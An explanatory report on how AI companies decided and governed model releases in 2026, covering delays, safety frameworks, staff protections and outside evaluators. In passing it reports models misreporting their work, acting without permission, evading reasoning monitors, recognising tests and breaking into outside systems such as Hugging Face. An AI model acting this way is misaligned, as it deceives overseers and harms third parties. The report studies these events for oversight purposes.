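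David Robinson criticizes OpenAI's culture as a whole. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its rules for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. People Matters reports that he wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes his demand that, before companies build more capable models, they have new science to ensure those models behave safely when nobody is looking.

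An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done both, but a company can hold back one model and still rush the next. Robinson is a named witness with direct knowledge who gave up a senior job, though claims about a culture are harder to check than claims that a test is missing. Iterative deployment worked tolerably well for the flattering update, which OpenAI could withdraw within days, but it would be a terrible way to learn about an irreversible harm.

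Staff at Anthropic have similar worries. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The fears show that some of the people closest to the models don't trust those who approve releases, but they aren't evidence of under-testing, because they concern decisions that nobody has made yet.

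### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Critics have also faulted companies for being too careful. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 could write fairly convincing paragraphs of English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and several universities studied possible misuse. No law required any of this, and OpenAI made each decision itself.

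When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and others complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they weren't allowed to study. The restriction also protected less than OpenAI had hoped, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the full model in August. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, withholding it made little difference. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the largest version already available. OpenAI said in its final report that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

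These results don't prove that the original decision was wrong, since nobody knew them in February. GPT-2 also had few practical uses, so the public lost little by waiting nine months. The critics had a stronger argument about access, because a developer that says a model is dangerous and lets nobody else examine it is asking for a lot of trust.

Anthropic's Mythos models were far more capable, and the company kept them from general release for about four months. It had the first of them in February 2026. In April, through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defence. General release followed in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as later writing that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month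 model lead".

Amodei was defending his company against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had a strong incentive to stress the cost. The delay could still have been worthwhile if the partners used it to repair software before attackers had similar tools. By October, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had a head start of only months, and organisations outside the partnership had less time than those inside it.

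An unauthorised group may also have gained access to Mythos despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post about the company. To show that four months was too long, a critic would need to compare what everyone else lost by waiting with the attacks that the new safeguards and early repairs prevented. Both are hard to estimate, and Anthropic is much better placed to try than its critics.

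### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI was days or weeks away from launching GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could complete difficult tasks with less human help than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that internal tests showed the model had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns, and the company dropped the launch.

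Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That sounds like a narrow miss, whereas *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plain failure. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell which description is fairer. There is strong evidence that OpenAI cancelled the launch, because a senior employee confirmed it on the record, but almost all the evidence about why comes from the company.

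Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had let good user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but this time the testers prevailed. The company may have learnt from the earlier mistake, and the testers now had measured results instead of a feeling. OpenAI also had more to lose. It had just disclosed that its models had gone beyond their instructions, and had paused training of the most advanced ones the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Another accident soon after a launch would have been very embarrassing, so OpenAI's self-interest also favoured caution.

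Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision to halt the model's rollout, but not the way OpenAI reached it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to do harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, more sceptical of the companies, said that the more they talk about slowing down, the less change we see.

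OpenAI was still under pressure to release a model when it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's stock market debut was days away, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI safety reports in detail, quotes OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to that report, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its written reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for stating these setbacks plainly but doubts that the safeguards would be enough if it mattered most.

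One reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 was that the model was not fully honest about its work. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. An outsider would need the results of all three models on the same tests to tell which happened. Even those results could mislead, because a model that more often recognises when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

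### When the tests themselves did harm

Models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems several times in 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the OpenAI case to an aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

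When testing harms outsiders, less of it is worth doing. In the example where four rounds at a cost of 1 unit each were best for society, adding 1 unit of harm to outsiders per round would lower the best number to three. A developer that ignores this harm could test too much, even if it also ignores much of the harm from release. Improving containment is preferable to running fewer tests because it reduces the harm from each round without losing what the round would reveal.

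OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after the model broke the company's instructions and published its test results online. According to Transformer, OpenAI later improved the safeguards and returned the model to internal use. One employee saw it as a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so hurt its own research. Staff were among the model's users, so the withdrawal had a real downside for the company even though it lost no sales.

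In September, another OpenAI model in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that training had only recently resumed, without internet access. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI restarted in stages, but nobody outside the company could easily confirm that. Stopping evaluations also keeps the company from learning about its models' dangers in the meantime.

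Anthropic temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). An essay by Amodei announced further delays on 30 November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Eadicicco make clear that a six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, and that the pause in releases is separate. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead describes the delays as a six-week postponement of a release.

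| Company | What it stopped or limited | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of one unreleased model | Until it had improved the safeguards |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days in the autumn of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Some tests with internet access | Temporarily |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
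| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its controls |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The companies chose the length of every pause and the conditions for ending it. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Amodei said Anthropic might extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. These conditions are better than none, but they let the people who are impatient to restart set the standard for approval.

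### Did caution pay Anthropic?

Anthropic's delays came at a convenient time. Its shares began trading on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that the company's prospectus, dated 26 October, had already listed a pretraining delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. After the listing, Anthropic presented the delay as an example of responsible leadership. The company had also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it was still releasing products that brought in money. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

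The most serious complaint in the blog post is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training begins. But its author accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay, even though it is less detailed.

The argument from timing is weaker. A large AI company has frequent product launches and financing events. If they come every three weeks, every day of the year is within 11 days of one, so even a sincere warning will look as if someone timed it to help sales. The author admits that he can't prove anyone timed a warning for that purpose.

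Other critics thought Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that regulating leading developers would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly partisan article. His objection applies much more to the law Amodei wants, which would make all leading developers slow down, than to a delay Anthropic imposed only on itself. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic's caution gave at least one rival an opportunity.

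Amodei calls the delays costly, and six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes how caution can benefit a company. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Customers sometimes have the same effect. If so, better staff and more sales offset part of the cost of delay.

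Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. That seems about right, though the public benefits from the delay whatever the motive. A selfish company that tests for three rounds because caution attracts engineers does more good than a sincere one that stops after the first. Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do when caution no longer benefits it. Anthropic may reach that point fairly soon, because investors now own shares in it and its valuation fell from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion by the end of November.

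### Decisions that never become stories

Journalists hear about disputed release decisions much more often than about routine ones. Suppose a company makes 50 release decisions and its staff seriously object to 10 of them. If reporters learn about half of the disputed decisions and one in 20 of the others, they will cover five disputed decisions and two undisputed ones. A reader of that coverage would think that staff seriously object to about 70 per cent of release decisions, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

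Current employees who talk to reporters risk their jobs, and OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint. Former employees can speak more freely, but those who left in anger may be more eager to talk than those who left for better pay. The number of anonymous sources is only weak evidence that a report is accurate, because eight people may be repeating what they heard in the same meeting.

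Company statements are biased in the other direction, and they can be slow. OpenAI disclosed the incident involving its internal model at least 10 weeks after it happened, according to Transformer. Google didn't disclose its May incidents until September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic identified three incidents of its own when staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, thinks this attack wouldn't have met the definition of a reportable incident in any of the three state AI safety laws. Companies can therefore legally omit a lot from their statements.

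Even a complete record of launches wouldn't show what would have happened if the companies had decided differently. An accident may expose the mistake when a company releases a model too early, as happened within days with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but a company that holds back a safe model can say its caution worked because nothing went wrong. Published cases therefore tend to reveal under-testing more readily than over-testing, and we can't use them to determine which is more common.

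If OpenAI still has GPT-6.1 Astra, it could narrow this gap by letting outside evaluators run the same tests on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 in a secure environment and publish the results. These could show how far GPT-6.1 fell short of OpenAI's standard and whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 to the same standard, but not how much harm GPT-6.1 would have done in public.

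## Reporting lines and staff protections inside AI companies

OpenAI overruled some of its testers when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, and listened to its researchers when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Leadership could do either because OpenAI's published rules give testers no power to stop a release. Most large AI developers publish such rules, usually in a document called a safety framework. A framework shows who has the right to decide, but it is much weaker evidence of what people do when a launch is close. For example, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

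### Who has the last word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so members who want another term have a reason not to oppose leadership. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by refusing to finish its review.

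It is less clear who runs the tests. In OpenAI's (2023) draft framework, a dedicated Preparedness team ran them and reported to the advisory group. The 2025 version names no team for the job, so OpenAI could keep or disband the Preparedness team without breaking its framework. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team remains.

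Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive made decisions jointly with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and relies on regular Risk Reports, with executive approval and external review, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust helps choose the company's directors but doesn't vote on releases.

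Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework also leave the decision inside the company.

| Company and document | Who reviews or recommends | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Scope and results of tests, and reasons for release |
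| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | External reviewers | Executives | Risk Reports, safety roadmaps and a record of policy changes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Internal safety councils | The councils approve the plan for handling a dangerous capability | Information for governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Model cards and research papers |

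Companies can also change their own frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) limits this a little. A large developer must publish a framework and can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking it. It must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its document for this law and the European Union's code of practice. Under these rules, OpenAI could lower a standard, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

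OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If it does, it must say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay stricter than the competitor. This policy is reasonable if OpenAI can't prevent the harm by keeping its safeguards, but it makes the approval threshold depend partly on the least careful competitor.

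### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

A release under the 2025 framework goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a warning sign. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of danger. The group can ask for deeper tests first, including tests by outsiders.
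3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further tests of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants these recommendations to disrupt its work as little as possible.
5. The chief executive or a delegate decides.
6. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.
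7. OpenAI publishes its results and reasons, which it may shorten or redact.

The group can disagree with the testers about the danger or the safeguards, and the chief executive can disagree with both. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and the board committee can demand any report. But nobody has to tell the committee that the testers or the group objected, and OpenAI's published reasons don't have to mention the objection. Directors may therefore never hear of a dispute, which would leave them unable to use their formal authority over it.

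In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a model at its framework's Critical level would need. It planned to update the framework before it had such a model, and to halt further development of any model that reached that level before the standards were ready. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days later.

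On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also set out the safeguards it required at this level, and the release began two days later. OpenAI had paused some training in August, though outsiders can't easily tell whether this was the halt it had promised.

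OpenAI therefore wrote the standard when the model that had to meet it already existed. The standard may still be good, since engineers can design safeguards more easily for a model they can study than for a hypothetical one. But OpenAI lost the benefit of committing to a standard in advance, because it was free to choose one that the model could already meet.

### What the board committee has done

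OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and says the committee oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member until September 2024, so for a few months he helped oversee his own decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee. It can halt a release, and when it makes safety decisions, it must consider only the mission of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

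Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for model delays twice and had often requested more information before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes this testimony as limited evidence that the oversight works. That seems fair. A director's sworn testimony is better evidence than anything in a framework, but two requests could be many or few, depending on how many releases the committee examined and how many of them deserved a delay.

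California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the case could force the company to disclose what the advisory group recommended and how leadership responded. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. Those claims are unproven.

### Use inside the company

The rules are looser for models that only staff use. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it publicly releases a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. While the model stays inside the company, it needs only security controls, such as protection against theft. A model rated High for hacking ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale" internal use, a term the framework doesn't define. Safeguards during development are required only at the Critical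 level.

The 2026 framework covers internal use of a model only when the model might get around oversight. SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries do not go to the public.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, praised the 2025 version for taking internal misbehaviour by models seriously, but complained that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which leaves the company committed to rather little. This criticism looks stronger after the break-ins of 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies often haven't had much safety testing and run without safeguards. Chan didn't cite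 a particular case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards in tests that led to break-ins.

Testers sometimes have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards. To measure how well a model can hack, they must use a version that doesn't refuse to try, and OpenAI's framework calls for this. But the safety of such a test then depends almost entirely on how well the test environment contains the model, so the test should need approval from someone who has checked that environment.

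OpenAI has tightened its internal rules since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Employees can still let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家, but OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI described safety cases for AI as an aspiration and was still writing the rules.

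OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A system called Control Room can stop any research task within 35 seconds, and a second model that monitors training can trigger the stop. OpenAI's testers have no comparable power over releases. The reliability of the safety cases also depends on who approves them. A research manager who approves the case for a project on which their own bonus depends has much the same conflict of interest as the testing team with a launch bonus.

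### Equity and exit agreements

Many employees of AI companies own shares or similar rights, so they gain from a successful launch and lose from a disaster. Suppose a tester has $2 million in shares. A launch would raise their value by 2 per cent, or $40,000, but a dangerous fault discovered afterwards would cut it by 25 per cent, or $500,000. The tester is financially better off stopping the launch if the chance of that happening is above 8 per cent. The shares give the tester a better incentive than a $50,000 bonus with losses capped at $20,000, which would always favour launching. However, harm to outsiders lowers the value of the shares only if the company ends up paying for it or loses customers over it.

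Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the Indian test of GPT-4, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

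Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat of losing it could still have deterred former employees from giving warnings, though outsiders can't count how many were withheld. A former employee who has $1 million at stake and sees a 20 per cent chance that the company will carry out the threat would lose $200,000 on average by speaking.

OpenAI soon dropped the equity clause and released most former employees from their promises. Later in 2024, it published a Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline and recognises the right of staff to go to government agencies. Any employee can use the policy to report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has promised to investigate reports and correct proven breaches. The framework provides no formal appeal for testers who think the advisory group followed the rules but judged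 the evidence badly.

In October 2024, Anthropic promised not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Its staff could report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer could go to the board, which is valuable because the officer helped make the decisions staff were most likely to complain about.

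### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53 has protected some employees of AI developers since January 2026. The AI Act extended the European Union's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, effective August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others |
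| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues on the safety side who can investigate or fix the problem | The company or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances |
| What a court can do | Order the company to stop retaliating, and award legal fees | Grant interim relief and compensation |
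| What the company must set up | An anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported (large developers only) | A channel that acknowledges reports within seven days and gives feedback within three months (companies with at least 50 workers) |

Both systems also make it harder for an employer to invent an excuse. In California, once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. This is one of the few ways a director is sure to hear about a serious dispute.

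California's SB 53 protects a narrow group of employees. It should cover most of a testing team, but probably not a sales engineer who comes across a worrying result. Other state law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off would have had no protection under the Act. Neither would anyone who took such a worry to a journalist.

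A breach of the company's own framework also counts as a breach of SB 53, so how well staff are protected depends partly on what the company has promised. If the company promises testers four weeks in its framework and gives them one, they can report that to the attorney general. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, they would have to show that one week was inappropriate. A company can therefore reduce what its staff may safely report by writing a vaguer framework.

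The European rules cover more people, but again mainly for reporting breaches of the law. They also apply through member countries' national laws, so a tester in San Francisco employed by an American parent company may not be able to use them.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests broader protection for staff on a hypothetical government AI project. It would cover anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, even if no one has broken a rule. She also recommends a dissent channel that must resolve each disagreement, with a representative speaking for employees to keep them anonymous. A company could adopt this channel without a new law, and it would give testers the appeal that OpenAI's framework lacks.

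### Chief executive or independent veto?

There are decent reasons to leave the release decision with the chief executive. One person can act quickly, and the public knows whom to blame, whereas committee members can blame each other. The chief executive also sees the downsides of delay, which a safety committee may overlook.

The chief executive's mistakes can still be worse than a committee's. Suppose delaying release for another month of testing loses society 4 units of benefit and would prevent a danger that does 200 units of harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. A chief executive whose company bears the whole loss from delay but only 30 units of the harm waits only if the chance is above about 13 per cent. A committee that counts all the harm but only a tenth of the loss from delay waits whenever the chance is above 0.2 per cent. Compared with the better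 choice, the chief executive's decision has an expected loss to society of almost 23 units at worst, and the committee's has one of 3.6.

The committee can also make the worse decision. If a month's delay loses 40 units, perhaps because patients need the system, waiting is worthwhile only when the danger is more than 20 per cent likely. The chief executive would always launch, which is right below that threshold. The committee would wait at anything over 2 per cent and could lose up to 36 units. An independent veto is therefore most useful for models whose worst harms are large compared with the loss from waiting.

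Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models, and she would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. Her proposal is for a government project, which has no shareholders expecting revenue. A similar board at a company would need its own access to the test records and members whom the chief executive couldn't remove.

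The objection that a veto would slow decisions is weaker than it seems. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system, set up in 1959, that cut the time urgent intelligence warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Most releases can wait much longer than that. The chief executive can also keep the power to stop a model in an emergency, since a veto is needed only for decisions to go ahead.

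A company that doesn't want to give up the final decision could make a smaller change by requiring the chief executive to give the board committee written reasons before releasing a model against the advice of the testing team or the safety group. The company would then wait a week before the release while the committee considered those reasons. Releases that neither group opposed would not be delayed.

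## Terms on which outside evaluators and auditors test AI models

Outside evaluators can't block a release, but they can warn people outside the company. How much they may say depends on the contract they sign before testing starts. The developer offers access to an unreleased model, and sometimes to internal records, and in return it usually gets a say in what the evaluator publishes.

### What OpenAI's evaluators agree to

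OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside evaluators. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their own results and the terms of the contract. They may publish research based on their work, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline the money. It says payment never depends on the results.

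The contracts also treat whatever an evaluator learns from an unreleased model as confidential. This does little harm if the model comes out a few weeks later. But if OpenAI withholds a model because of an evaluator's findings, the findings stay secret unless OpenAI agrees to publish them, so the public may hear least about the most important tests. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

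METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 combined good access with poor terms. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final version of the model and one without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about risks. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Lawyers can reasonably check for trade secrets, but it's hard to see why a communications department, whose job is to protect the company's image, needs the power to hold up a safety finding. METR did at least disclose the condition at the top of its summary.

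OpenAI has the final say over its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). An evaluator whose work appears only in a system card depends on OpenAI to summarise it fairly.

Evaluators don't always get the version the public will use. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its tests since 2024, includes an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and near-final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Apollo also lists Claude Opus 4.6, on which it declined to give any formal assessment. Evaluators should be able to decline and to say publicly that they did. Otherwise a developer can cite the mere fact of an outside test as reassurance.

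### Better terms for reviewing Anthropic's reports

METR has had more freedom when reviewing Anthropic's own reports on risk. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer (METR, 2026). Anthropic required five redactions, and METR commented on them publicly, which gave readers an informed opinion on whether the hidden text mattered. METR thought that one of the four redactions labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that the label on the fifth was incomplete. It also judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from the five passages.

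Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. That conclusion relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The fact that this verdict was published is a good sign that the terms worked, although we can't tell how many similar verdicts other developers have softened or blocked.

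However, METR published its review of the February section only in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews can improve the next report, but they came too late to affect any release that Anthropic approved in the meantime.

METR has also tried separating assessments from releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed publicly but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). No launch depended on the result, so nobody had to choose between finishing the assessment and meeting a launch date.

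### Government testers

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

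Much of this work resembles joint repair more than auditing. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two security flaws that seemed harmless at first. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI could take over a session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

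The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It received non-public versions of models with some protections removed, along with internal policy documents, and met OpenAI weekly. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. These accounts rely on OpenAI, which has an incentive to describe the flaws it has already fixed.

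Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither loses income by criticising a developer. They can still lose access, because the agreements are voluntary.

### How dependence on access affects a report

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. It asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps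 in the data.

The investigators changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access it eventually gave them. But they said they made some drafting and redaction decisions for fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

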